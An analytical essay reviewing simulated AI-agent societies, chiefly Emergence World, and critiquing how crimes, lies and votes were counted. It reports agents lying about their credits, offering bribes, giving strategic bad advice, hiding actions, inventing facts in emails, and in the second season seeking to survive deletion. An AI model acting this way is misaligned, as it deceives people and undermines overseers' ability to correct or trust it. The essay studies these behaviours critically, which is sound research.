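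The arson counts also conflict. The table lists 28 arsons by Flora, but an appendix lists 56, one more than the table's arson total for the whole town. Someone may have counted each fire twice, but other details support a number above 28. On day 10 Kade accused Flora of having burned 27 buildings, and the appendix says Flora burned 12 more on day 12. If both are right, Flora had set at least 39 fires by then. Adding 28 arsons would bring the table's overall total to 265, still 87 short of the blog post's.

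Those 12 fires are also hard to fit with the crime curve. The records begin on 29 March, so day 12 fell on 9 April at the earliest, after crime had supposedly levelled off.

The worlds must have run longer than the stated 15 days. A table of daily totals covers 17 dates, from 29 March to 14 April, but a 15-day run starting at any hour on 29 March would have ended on 13 April. The blog post mentions a "day 16", which is probably closer to the actual length. The extra time doesn't change which towns survived, but it does affect any comparison of totals or daily rates. In the Gemini world, 14 April has more flagged actions than any other date, 124 out of 1,018.

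The blog post and the paper also disagree about the votes. According to the blog post, the Claude world had the highest participation, and approval in the Grok and mixed worlds was between 55 and 85 percent, the range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy. According to the paper, the mixed world had the highest participation and an approval rate close to 55 percent, the level below which they describe a world as gridlocked, while Grok's few proposals passed with high approval. This disagreement is more worrying than the one over crimes because votes are among the easiest things in the simulation to count.

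The basic finding still holds despite these discrepancies: two towns stayed intact, two died out and one was damaged. But it is unwise to rely on exact figures for the mixed world, and most of the paper's argument about the influence of other agents depends on that world.

The logs could quickly resolve nearly all of these discrepancies. A list of every successful punch, theft and arson, with the agent and time, would show which total is right and whether the two totals come from the same run. In June, however, the repository had replays of all five worlds but not yet the promised tool-call data. No outside group appears to have published a reanalysis by early December 2026, so the missing 115 crimes and Flora's other 28 fires remain unexplained.

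### How the press told it

The study reached a large audience. A list of coverage of Akkil and colleagues' project has more than 40 items in about ten languages, and roughly a third of the headlines mention Grok. The Independent wrote in its headline that Elon Musk's Grok destroyed the world in four days.

Some of the errors in the coverage are minor. *Fortune*'s *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports the Claude world's 332 votes as 332 votes in favour. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* says the models could create libraries and police stations, but the designers had built these beforehand. heise's *Research simulation* presents the mixed world as a second attempt after every model had failed alone, but it ran alongside the others, and the Claude world had lost nobody.

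The articles' omissions matter more. The blog post states that the company ran each configuration several times, that the figures come from one run, and that the findings are not causal claims about the models. Angelo's article, whose headline calls Claude the safest, mentions none of this, nor that the models were cheaper versions. Journalists who relied on the blog post also could not have learned about the lying in the Claude world, because the post covers only the crimes. The paper gives a more mixed view of Claude.

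Months later, in September, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* still gave survival as the motive in its headline. The published results do not establish a motive, and the Claude agents survived without committing a crime. According to the article, the researchers also think the models were inclined to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That may be true of the Gemini world, but the Grok agents turned to crime within hours.

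The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on the study, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), dated 14 May and with a summary written by an AI system. "Hazard" is a defensible label for behaviour that could cause damage elsewhere, but the buildings burned in this case existed only in a database, which matters to anyone counting the monitor's entries. Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, was more cautious than many of the headlines, and according to Avaz stressed that the results are not a direct forecast of the real world.

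### A second season

The repository had already announced a second season with larger models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, plus a mixed world. The season was under way by early July, when the French business site JDN published an interview with Nitta, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026).

The company released results from Emergence World 2 on 15 September. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), published by Bloomberg, reported that this time seven worlds ran for 16 days. The researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. They reported that agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their actions, and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. In one scenario, the agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill"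 another agent. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

These results can't confirm or refute those of the first season, because the company changed the models and the number of worlds and added the shocks. Each of these changes could explain a difference between the seasons. The agents' bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when researchers set out to provoke it, although a deliberate attack is a fair test of a system that companies want to sell as secure.

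Repeating the five worlds would be more informative about the original claims, but this will become harder as vendors withdraw old models. When a model is withdrawn, Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest available successor, but a town run on a successor would be a new experiment.

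## How are outcomes counted, and do the counts mean what they seem to?

Akkil and colleagues score each town on eleven measures, which they call Agent World Indicators. They describe the set as deliberately incomplete and give no overall score, because a town that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Most of the indicators are simple counts from the log of tool calls. It is harder to judge from those counts whether a town is "safe", "healthy" or "deliberative".

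### The eleven indicators

Of the two safety indicators, one counts crimes, which are successful punches, thefts and arsons, and the other counts "soft violations" such as lies and bribes, which agents commit through ordinary speech. A third indicator, population health, is the number of agents alive at the end plus any new residents the town created, though no town created any. It does not distinguish agents that starved from agents that their neighbours voted out.

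Politics also has two indicators, the share of votes cast in favour and the number of articles added to the constitution.

Three more measure how much of the world the agents used: the share of buildings that at least three agents visited, the share of the 117 non-criminal tools that at least three agents used, and the number of tools the agents invented. The minimum of three prevents one agent's behavior from counting as the whole town's. The published shares of buildings are all consistent with a total of 17 or 34 buildings, so one building moves the score by about six or three percentage points. Visits by agents that later died still count, which is how the mixed world reached 100 percent with three survivors.

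Public expression is measured by the number of blog and billboard posts. Akkil and colleagues call these posts voluntary, but the constitution requires every agent to take part in the billboard, and a good blog post refills the influence meter.

The last two indicators, for relationships and the economy, need formulas. An agent can label any other agent with one of 20 relationship types. In a town of $n$ agents, the share of possible bonds is

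$$\text{bonds} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (A, B) \text{ in which } A \text{ has labelled } B}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs. The Gemini world had 43 labelled pairs, which gives a score of 0.48. A "rival" label counts as much as "best friend", so ten agents who all labelled one another rivals could score the maximum of 1.

Simpson's D measures how varied the labels are. If $p_i$ is the share of labels that belong to type $i$, then

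$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

D is the chance that two labels picked at random are of different types. If six labels in ten are "collaborator", three are "friend" and one is "rival", D is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Akkil and colleagues read a value above 0.75 as a roughly even spread. But the highest possible value depends on how many types are in use. Four types in equal shares give exactly 0.75, which is not above the threshold. The Claude world used five types, which allow at most 0.80, and scored 0.65. The Gemini world used nine, which allow at most 0.89, and scored 0.68. Relative to these maximums, the Claude world's labels were more evenly spread.

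The Gini coefficient measures inequality, here in the credits that surviving agents held at the end. For holdings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the usual formula is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and at most $(n-1)/n$, when one agent has everything. Suppose that three survivors hold 0, 1 and 8 credits. The gaps between them are 1, 8 and 7, which add up to 16. Dividing by 27, the number of agents times their total credits, gives a G of 0.59, which happens to match the published figure for the mixed world. If the richest agent now gives three credits to the poorest, the gaps shrink to 2, 2 and 4, and G drops to 0.30. That one gift moves G from just below what Akkil and colleagues call substantial concentration (0.60) to well inside their range for a healthy economy (below 0.40). They acknowledge that the coefficient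 is unstable in such small populations. It also depends on when it is measured, since an agent that has just paid for energy looks poor.

The ceiling also makes scores hard to compare between populations of different sizes. The mixed world, with three agents, scored 0.59 out of a possible 0.67, while the Claude world, with ten, scored 0.48 out of a possible 0.90.

The scorecard has changed. In June, the project's repository still listed nine indicators, which didn't include soft violations or invented tools. Akkil and colleagues also defined the two exploration measures differently there, as the numbers of locations and tools per agent. They expect further changes, which is reasonable for a new method, but they don't say whether they set the thresholds before or after seeing the results.

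### Crimes per day of life

Akkil and colleagues report crimes as running totals so that bursts and lulls show on a graph. The totals are much less suitable for ranking the towns, because dead agents commit no crimes. A population that destroys itself quickly stops adding to its total, which can make its town look less criminal than one whose agents survived.

The press mostly used total crime counts. Spider's Web's *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, calls the Gemini town the most criminal and its 683 crimes the record. Grok's town had about as many crimes per day. Angelo's headline in *Fortune* highlights Grok, with 180 crimes and extinction within four days.

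A fairer measure divides the crimes by agent-days, where one agent-day is one agent alive for one day:

$$\text{crime rate} = \frac{\text{crimes}}{\text{agent-days}}$$

Ten agents who live for 15 days make 150 agent-days, and ten who all live for four days make 40.

| World | Crimes | Agent-days, at most | Crimes per agent-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 683 | 150 | 4.6 |
| Grok | 183 | 40 | 4.6 or more |
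| Mixed | 352 | 150 | 2.3 or more |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 70 | 0.03 or more |
| Claude | 0 | 150 | 0 |

On this measure, the Gemini and Grok towns had equal crime rates. The Grok rate is based on every agent surviving to the end of the fourth day. If agents lived three days on average, it would be 6.1. But the logs contain Grok violations on six calendar dates, so the last agents may have lived slightly longer than four days, which would lower the rate. The Gemini rate would also fall slightly, to 4.3, if that run actually lasted 16 days.

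An average over the whole run can still mislead if behaviour changes over time, so it helps to compare the two worlds over the same dates. By 3 April, the language model that screened the logs had flagged 414 actions in the Grok world and 195 in the Gemini world. These flags overstate the number of crimes because the model also counted attempts and mentions, and it did so more in the Grok world. If it overcounted at a steady rate in the Gemini world, the 195 flags there correspond to about 130 crimes, compared with 183 in the Grok world. Grok's agents therefore seem to have committed more crimes while both towns existed. Gemini's agents caught up later, when flags there rose from an average of 37 a day over the first eight dates to 80 a day over the last nine.

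Akkil and colleagues also publish rates per action, and by this measure the Gemini world's rate is higher, at 5.3 percent against 4.6 percent for the Grok world. (Grok's two rates are both 4.6 by coincidence.) Agents that act more often have more chances to commit a crime each day, so someone deciding how long to leave agents alone would want the rate per day, while someone comparing the choices that models make would want the rate per action.

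### Votes that were never cast

The voting rule by itself could produce much of the Claude world's 98 percent approval, which Akkil and colleagues describe in their blog post as a rubber-stamp dynamic without meaningful dissent.

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal. We would expect this average if voting usually stopped when a proposal received its sixth vote, not counting the author's, and passed automatically. An opponent who came to the town hall after that would not have been counted.

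A lot of opposition could have gone unrecorded. If all nine eligible residents had voted on every proposal, there would have been 522 votes, so 190 are missing. About 325 of the recorded votes were in favour. Support would have been 62 percent if all the missing votes had been against, and 99 percent if all had been in favour. By Akkil and colleagues' own standard, only the lower figure is healthy.

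Only about one in fifty of the votes cast was against, though, so opposition could have been that large only if opponents consistently voted late or stayed away. Staying away is a plausible strategy, because under this rule not voting hurts a proposal as much as voting against it. But the ten agents, all copies of one model, may simply have agreed, even though their prompt told them not to vote for everything. Agreement seems the likelier explanation, but the 98 percent figure is not a usable measure of how much they agreed.

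The vote records could show which explanation is right. If some proposals have a seventh or eighth vote in favour, voting did not stop at the sixth and the low dissent is probably real. Failed attempts to vote on a closed proposal, or critical comments from agents that never voted, would suggest that voting closed before some dissent was counted.

The rule also distorts comparisons with other towns on Akkil and colleagues' scale, where 55 to 85 percent approval counts as healthy. If voting stops when the result is certain, a proposal that passes in a full town has at least six votes in favour and at most three against, so its approval is 67 percent or more. A defeated proposal has four votes against and at most five in favour, so its approval is 56 percent or less. The indicator therefore largely measures how many proposals pass. Among those that pass, one more vote against can change the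 rating from rubber stamp to healthy, since six to one is 86 percent approval and six to two is 75 percent.

Akkil and colleagues give no source for the band and no evidence that towns inside it do better. The Gemini town was inside the band and had the most crimes, while the Claude town was far above it and had none. Spider's Web still described the Gemini town's voting as closer to real democracy.

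### A language model as judge

The agents had tools for committing crimes but none specifically for lying, so counting lies required reading their messages. Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge to classify the 70,489 actions logged across the five worlds. They set its temperature to zero to make its answers as consistent as possible. The judge received the log in batches of 50 actions, including speech, plans and private diary entries, and decided whether each action involved violence, theft, arson, deception or hoarding.

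The judge caught every punch, theft and arson that the tool records show. It also flagged many actions that were not crimes, such as failed attempts and diary entries about an earlier theft. Across all categories, it flagged 1,018 actions in the Gemini world, where the agents committed 683 crimes; 414 in the Grok world, where they committed 183; and 23 in the GPT-5-mini world, where they committed two. Akkil and colleagues therefore say they don't use the judge's figures for crimes.

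The published rates per action may have been calculated from flags rather than crimes. The rate for the GPT-5-mini world is 0.4 percent. If that represents two crimes, ten agents performed only about 500 actions in most of a week. If it represents 23 flags, they performed nearly 6,000. Subtracting the totals implied for the other worlds from the 70,489 actions overall leaves about 36,000 for the Claude world if the rates count crimes, or about 20,000 if they count flags. The lower figure is close to what one would expect from Kade's 1,826 actions there, while the higher one is twice the expected number.

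If so, the true crime rates were about 3.6 percent of actions in the Gemini world and 2 percent in the Grok world. The tenfold drop in Grok agents' violations between their own world and the mixed one would be closer to fivefold. The published rates for the mixed world come from tool records and are not directly comparable with these.

### Checking the lies against the ledger

Akkil and colleagues also checked the judge's findings on deception, which they measured more carefully than anything else in the study. They compared every flag with the credit ledger, which records each payment, theft and reward, and with the records of votes and actions.

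| World | Flags | Confirmed lies | Declared experiments | False flags | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the typical lie, an agent asked one neighbour after another for help, saying it had no credits and would soon shut down, when the ledger showed that it had some. In the Grok world, Mira begged for a single credit while holding about 15. An agent can misstate its balance by accident if a payment arrives after the program has written its prompt, but Mira repeated the claim for long enough to rule this out.

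A successful plea of this kind also improves the measure of economic vitality, which counts credits that agents voluntarily give each other. The measure excludes theft but includes gifts obtained by lying.

A judge without a ledger can go badly wrong. In the Gemini world, one agent correctly complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and set a fire, but the judge flagged the complaint as a fabrication. In the mixed world, the judge flagged four offers by Claude agents to pay for votes, which may be improper but are not lies. Leaving aside the experiments and the flags that nobody could check, 14 of 53 flags were wrong.

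The audit led to the study's most surprising result, that the only world without crimes had the most confirmed lies. All of the flags there date from 7 April (the tenth date in the records) or later, so a nine-day run would have shown neither crime nor deception. This is one of the study's better arguments for long runs.

The claim that the Claude agents were the least honest is less certain. Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 flags come from about six episodes, because one plea to five neighbours counts as five. If the two experiments account for two of these episodes, the 18 lies come from about four. They don't give the number of episodes for the other worlds, so we can't tell which world had the most. How long the agents lived also affects the number of lies, as it does for crime. The Claude world had 0.12 confirmed lies per agent-day, and the Grok world had at least 0.10.

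The ledger also exposes some kinds of lies better than others. It can reveal lies about money, and all the confirmed lies in the Claude world were about money. Half of the flags in the Gemini world concerned claims of actions that leave no record, such as rewriting the ledger, so they could not count as confirmed. The ledger also would not expose an agent that deceives others about its intentions.

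Whether the 11 remaining flags in the Claude world should count depends on the definition used. Anvil and others deliberately spread false claims as declared experiments to see how the town would react, and the town's own articles on testable claims rewarded such work. Akkil and colleagues excluded these cases, which would have brought the Claude world's total to 29.

### What the judge missed

An audit of flagged actions can find false alarms but not lies the judge missed. Akkil and colleagues give several reasons for calling their figures lower bounds. The judge saw only the first 300 characters of each action's details and no actions from other batches. When a request to the judge failed, the program recorded all 50 actions in the batch as innocent. This happened to four batches each in the Claude and Grok worlds and one in the Gemini world. The judge also largely missed misleading omissions,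 since they contain no false sentence to flag.

The judge also came from the same family as the model that ran the Gemini world, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured any resulting bias. There is some evidence against a strong bias, because they attribute ten of the twelve confirmed lies in the mixed world, where the judge read several models side by side, to Gemini agents. (They also write that all three flags against Grok agents held up, which would bring the total to 13, not twelve.) A second judge from another company would be an easy check. A person could also read a few hundred random unflagged messages from each world, which would give the first estimate of how much the judge missed.

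Other researchers have found far more deception. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents running on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that did not mention deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived one another in 28.65 percent of messages, compared with 21.65 percent for agents with competing goals. In the Claude world, confirmed lies made up roughly one action in a thousand. The models, situations and definitions all differ, and most actions in Emergence World are not messages, so the gap is weak evidence of which agents are more honest. But the study also found that a shared goal does not prevent deception, which makes the result from the peaceful Claude town less surprising.

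The amount of bribery and vote-buying depends on whether offers count. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Akkil and colleagues counted a bought vote only if they found an offer, a payment or promised vote in return, and the vote itself. Only two deals across all five worlds met this test, and in one of them the recipient returned the money. No bribe was completed. The Grok agents were therefore the most corrupt in the study if offers count, but almost entirely clean if only completed deals do. For a company worried about what its agents might attempt, the number of offers is more relevant.

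### Whose word for it?

Akkil and colleagues also gave each town a label, such as "collapse" or "stable deliberative governance". They chose the labels themselves, picking the best fit from five written descriptions. They don't report inter-rater agreement, which is how often people give the same case the same label when working independently. It would be useful here because the GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet the definition of collapse but received other labels.

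The five descriptions were probably written with these five towns in mind, since the numbers match and the last description is called "high-complexity mixed dynamics". Akkil and colleagues plan to have Gemini 2.5 Flash assign the labels and to compare its answers with their own. This would show whether a model can reproduce their judgement, but not whether the judgement was right. A better test would be to have two people label all the unpublished repeats without knowing which model ran which town.

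Even the least disputed label, "stable deliberative governance", is doubtful. It requires proposals and votes to take up a substantial part of the agents' daily actions, but in the Claude world the 58 proposals and 332 votes were about 2 percent of some 20,000 actions. Reading and discussing proposals would raise that share, but Akkil and colleagues did not count those actions. They also call the votes a rubber stamp in the blog post, although the label describes them as deliberation.

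These are problems of construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is named after. Akkil and colleagues list construct validity among their limitations and call their measures of crime and governance imperfect proxies. For example, they counted new constitutional articles, which shows how much law a town wrote, but they did not measure whether the agents obeyed it.

The crime count has a similar weakness, and it gives a punch the same weight as a fire. The prompt lists punching as a way to refill the influence meter but also describes violence as criminal. The arson tool's description limits its use to characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that sets a fire may therefore be breaking a rule, or it may be playing a role included in the description. The count is the same either way, but only rule-breaking would be much of a warning about how the model would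 treat real property.

It is unclear whether lying was against the rules. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the acts the agents were explicitly told not to commit in their description of the set-up, but they say in their definition of soft violations that such acts break no explicit rule. The published prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal, and the descriptions of the punching, stealing and arson tools carry similar warnings. Neither these texts nor the five original articles of the constitution forbid lying.

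## What have other simulated societies shown?

Emergence World compares models inside one kind of town, so it can't show what scarcity, memory or the agents' instructions contributed. Two smaller simulations from 2026 keep the models fixed and vary those factors in much plainer worlds, with five runs of each version. A third project, the AI Village, has almost no controlled comparisons, but its agents have used the real internet for more than a year and a half.

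### Short lives and lasting notes

In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin place 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step, and gains more by walking onto food. It can also give energy to a neighbour or steal from one. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so a population lasts only if its members reproduce, which takes at least 50 units of energy. A child inherits its parent's scores for personality traits like openness and dominance, with small random changes. All the agents run on the same open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

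An agent normally sees the nearby cells, its previous step and a short note it wrote to itself. The only things that outlive it are its children and its *artifacts*, which are pieces of text it leaves in a cell. Any agent in the same cell can read, edit, take or destroy an artifact.

The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for 3,000 steps or until everyone had died. A full run spans at least 30 successive lifetimes, but no agent acts more than 100 times. By comparison, Kade, an agent in Emergence World's mixed town, acted 4,122 times. The design is useful for studying how a group's written culture changes, but it can show little about how one agent changes over a long life.

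The published averages for six of the versions differ a great deal:

| Version | What differs from the core version | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
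| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Inert | Agents can write artifacts but can't see them afterwards | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The remaining two versions removed the personalities and charged 10 energy for each artifact.

The creative agents wrote a lot, neglected food and almost never had children, so their populations died out soon after the first generation. The only change was a final paragraph in the prompt with instructions to balance survival and creative expression.

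The researchers also report that agents with plenty of food were unusually aggressive and quick to defend territory. These agents also had the longer memory, so the fairer comparison is with the version that combined long memory with scarce food. Populations in that version lasted nearly twice as long as those with plenty of food. Plentiful food may therefore have done harm, although five runs of each version are weak evidence for it.

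### Norms, roles and family trees of texts

Agents in several runs divided up work by writing guides for one another. One guide suggested that agents with high openness explore unknown areas while more neurotic ones look after safety. Other agents set up systems for sharing energy, which later agents extended. Cooperation was much more common than theft or conflict in every version, and the researchers attribute this partly to how chat models are trained.

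Late in one run, the texts became political. An artifact from step 2603 contained an order for all beings to report to position (0,6) and a threat against those who did not. Manifestos for freedom followed, and another text, from step 2790, contained a warning that unauthorised collaboration would be punished with destruction. This dispute lasted 187 steps, longer than any agent can live, so it must have passed from one generation to the next through artifacts or messages.

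It is less clear that anyone could have obeyed the order, because coordinates in TerraLingua are relative to each agent's own position. The coordinates (0,6) mean six cells north of the reader, so they refer to a different cell as soon as the reader moves.

The inert version is the best test of what artifacts do, because its agents could write artifacts but not read them. Its communities showed the least division of labour and collective memory of any version, but the most shared norms, at 0.63 per community. The researchers suggest that these norms were short-lived because nobody could write them down for others, but they don't report how long norms lasted in any version. The evidence that artifacts preserve plans and records is therefore stronger than the evidence that they preserve norms.

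The researchers also traced which artifacts built on earlier ones. The longest chain averaged 175 artifacts in the core version and 51 in the inert one, where agents couldn't read artifacts. Agents in the inert version could have built on their own earlier texts from memory or on what they heard about other agents' texts, or the analysis may have found links that weren't there. Only the excess over 51 is therefore evidence that agents built on what they had read.

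Agents with the longer memory produced the longest chains, averaging 200, in less than half the time. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that a longer memory did not help cultural development. The longer memory did shorten the population's life and reduce the number of artifacts per agent.

### An AI model as anthropologist

A single run can produce thousands of artifacts, too many for people to study closely. The researchers therefore built the *AI Anthropologist*, a set of prompts that instruct two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, to analyse the logs after a run. The agents never see the results, so they can't adjust their behaviour to score well.

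The model analyzes each agent in two stages. First it reads the agent's log and attaches labels from a fixed list, such as deception, altruism or record keeping. It must support each label with an exact quotation and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Then, given a second prompt, it checks every label against the log and keeps, corrects or discards it. The procedure for groups is similar, except that an ordinary algorithm first sorts the agents into communities by how much they interacted.

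The model scores the novelty of each new text artifact from 0 to 5, compared with everything written earlier in the run, and the researchers average five such scores. In the core version, only about 0.4 percent of artifacts scored above 3. The model also names each artifact's likely ancestors, and the researchers keep the links to which it assigns a confidence of at least 0.7.

The quotations make it harder for the model to invent events. The audit is a weaker safeguard, because a model that misreads a log once may misread it the same way again. The researchers say they compared the Anthropologist's analyses with human assessments, but they publish no figures from this comparison, so the Anthropologist's error rate is unknown.

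Some of the rules also make organised culture easier to find. When an artifact fits two categories, the model must choose the more complex one, so an artifact that could be either a plan or an institution is counted as an institution. On average, 41 percent of a community's members read a given artifact, compared with 6 percent of outsiders. The researchers take this as a sign of shared group memory, but the algorithm had grouped agents into communities partly because they met, talked and exchanged artifacts.

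Outsiders can check all of this, because the researchers have released the code and the data.

### When thinking costs energy

*The Energy Society* puts survival pressure on the act of thinking itself. Its agents pay for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces, including the tokens of their private reasoning. The cost of a call is

$$C = k \cdot T \cdot S^{\alpha}$$

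where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model, roughly in billions of parameters. The researchers set k to 0.015 and α to 0.5, which makes the price rise with the square root of the size. For a model of size 4, 1,000 tokens cost 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 energy. For a model of size 9, they cost 0.015 × 1,000 × 3 = 45.

Five agents live in this world, each running on a different small model: Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A run lasts 30 simulated days of one round each. In each round, the agents recommend actions to one another, and then each one attempts a job, donates energy or does nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 energy, and agents that solve the same job share the reward. An agent that runs out of energy is deactivated until another agent donates to it.

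The researchers tested a standard setting and five variants: no size penalty, no discussion, no memory, half as many jobs, and an option to sabotage. In each setting, they told the agents to maximise their own energy in some runs and the group's total in others. They repeated each combination with five seeds, which fix the jobs on offer, for a total of 60 runs.

In the standard competitive setting, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. On average, Qwen3-8B lasted 14 rounds and Qwen3.5-9B lasted five. Without the size penalty, no agent ran out of energy.

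The penalty was only part of the larger models' problem. The energy figures from the setting without it imply that Qwen3.5-9B produced about 10,000 tokens per round, while the three small models produced between 3,700 and 4,700. Removing the penalty also reduced the energy every model used for thinking, to 15 per 1,000 tokens. If the rate had been 30 for all models, as it usually was for the small ones, and their behavior had not changed, both larger models would still have used more energy than they gained.

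### Generous agents and an unused weapon

Competing agents almost never donated. When the researchers gave the agents a shared goal in the standard setting, Gemma4-E4B spent 29 percent of its actions on donations. Nearly all the donations went to the two larger models, which received 59 across the five runs. Donating led to the deactivation of Gemma4-E4B in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one, although neither was ever deactivated when competing.

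The researchers describe this as self-sacrifice, but it was also a poor way to reach the goal. Qwen3.5-9B earned back only about 36 of every 100 units of energy it used, so reviving it usually reduced the group's total energy. The donations also did little to increase activity. The five agents were active for a combined 112 of a possible 150 rounds per run under the shared goal, compared with 109 when they competed. The agents seem to have tried to keep everyone active, although their instructions concerned total energy.

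Discussion helped the agents avoid wasted effort. Without it, competing agents chose the same job as another agent 21 times per run, compared with 13 when they could talk, and they attempted fewer hard jobs. Without memory, they attempted many more hard jobs, presumably because they could not see how often they had failed.

In the sabotage setting, an agent could spend 10 energy to make one job worthless to everybody. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total and only when competing. This is weak evidence of the models' restraint, because sabotage used up an agent's turn and gained it nothing, whereas a thief in Emergence World kept the victim's credits. A better test would reward sabotage.

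The agents also competed in an easier way, by giving bad advice. They recommended the same job to several others, but not to themselves, more often when competing than when they shared a goal. This difference suggests that at least some of the bad advice was strategic, though an agent may also give such advice by mistake. Some agents also asked competitors for donations.

The researchers present these findings as hypotheses, given the small models and the five seeds.

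### Who could steer the AI Village

The AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer and email account, and all the agents share a group chat. The operators usually set a new goal every week or few weeks. Between April and December 2025, they gave 16 goals to a total of 19 models, such as organising an event, reducing global poverty and running an experiment on human subjects.

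At first, anyone watching could write in the chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*. The operators later closed the chat to viewers, but their accounts disagree about when. Binksmith says it was open from April to August 2025. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says it closed midway through a contest to run merchandise shops. That contest began on 26 June and had ended by 16 July, according to the timeline of AI Digest, the charity behind the project.

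The date the chat closed affects which achievements can be credited to the agents alone. Tekofsky lists $200 in merchandise sales among the agents' achievements with the chat closed, but also reports that viewers could still post in it for the first half of the contest.

From July to September 2025, the operators stepped in mainly when agents gave up or met technical problems they couldn't solve. They also stopped agents from unintentionally misleading participants in the agents' experiment about payment and ethics approval. By June 2026, the operators were giving less direction than in the early months, sending one to four steering messages in a typical 20-hour week. But they exercised more control over what left the Village, and agents now needed permission before contacting people who had not written to them first.

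Emails and websites can still influence the agents, and the operators choose most of the goals.

### Persistence, invented facts and working together

Tekofsky concludes that agents became much more persistent during 2025. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 2.5 Pro was misclicking, but it spent two weeks convinced that its computer had trapped it and published a plea for help. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through similar setbacks, and GPT-5.2 has shown none of o3's habits. Even the later agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks.

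The newer models also had longer days, different neighbours and revised instructions, which may explain some of the improvement. The best comparison is between agents in the same contest. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. But better models haven't improved every result. In May 2026, the AI Village blog published a post titled "More capable AI, less money raised".

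Invented facts were a problem throughout the year. While the agents were planning an event, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Every other agent accepted this, and the group lost more than eight hours. Later, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others. Most of the emails contained false claims, such as invented partnerships. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses.

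The operators searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* also reports that models rarely state an intention to lie. The figure understates how often the agents said false things, since most of their false claims came with no such statement, and a false email can mislead its recipient whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

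Agents can also invent explanations together. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 suddenly stopped adding numbered fragments to a shared website. As the gap grew to several hours, the other agents decided that the silence was intentional, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*.

Working as a group had mixed effects. During a contest to complete games, agents announced which ones they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher. In repeats without the shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they tried. But when the operators gave a Village goal to a single agent, it was usually about as effective as the whole Village. They ran only a few such tests, but the results raise doubts about whether the extra agents helped much.

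Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning they show what can happen but not how often. Each model normally has one agent with one history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded errors in its memory and came to expect more, and a fresh copy might never have developed that habit. The operators once ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 on a different scaffold and, over four months, noticed no major difference in competence between the two. They have since released more than a year of transcripts to researchers.

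### Fifty agents with nothing to do

Of the reports on other long simulations in 2026, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* describes its method in the most useful detail. Researchers at Stanford and the company Prior Computers gave 50 agents invented personal backgrounds and let them communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had no task and no need to earn anything. All of them ran on Qwen3.5-122B, and the researchers ran the same setup ten times.

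In every run, the agents talked with many others in the first hours and then narrowed their contacts to a few lasting partners. Some pairs recurred across runs, and those that formed in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. Similarity in personality hardly predicted which pairs would last. The tone of the first two hours of contact predicted this better, and pairs whose emotions were both strong and similar were 1.24 times as likely as average to become lasting partners.

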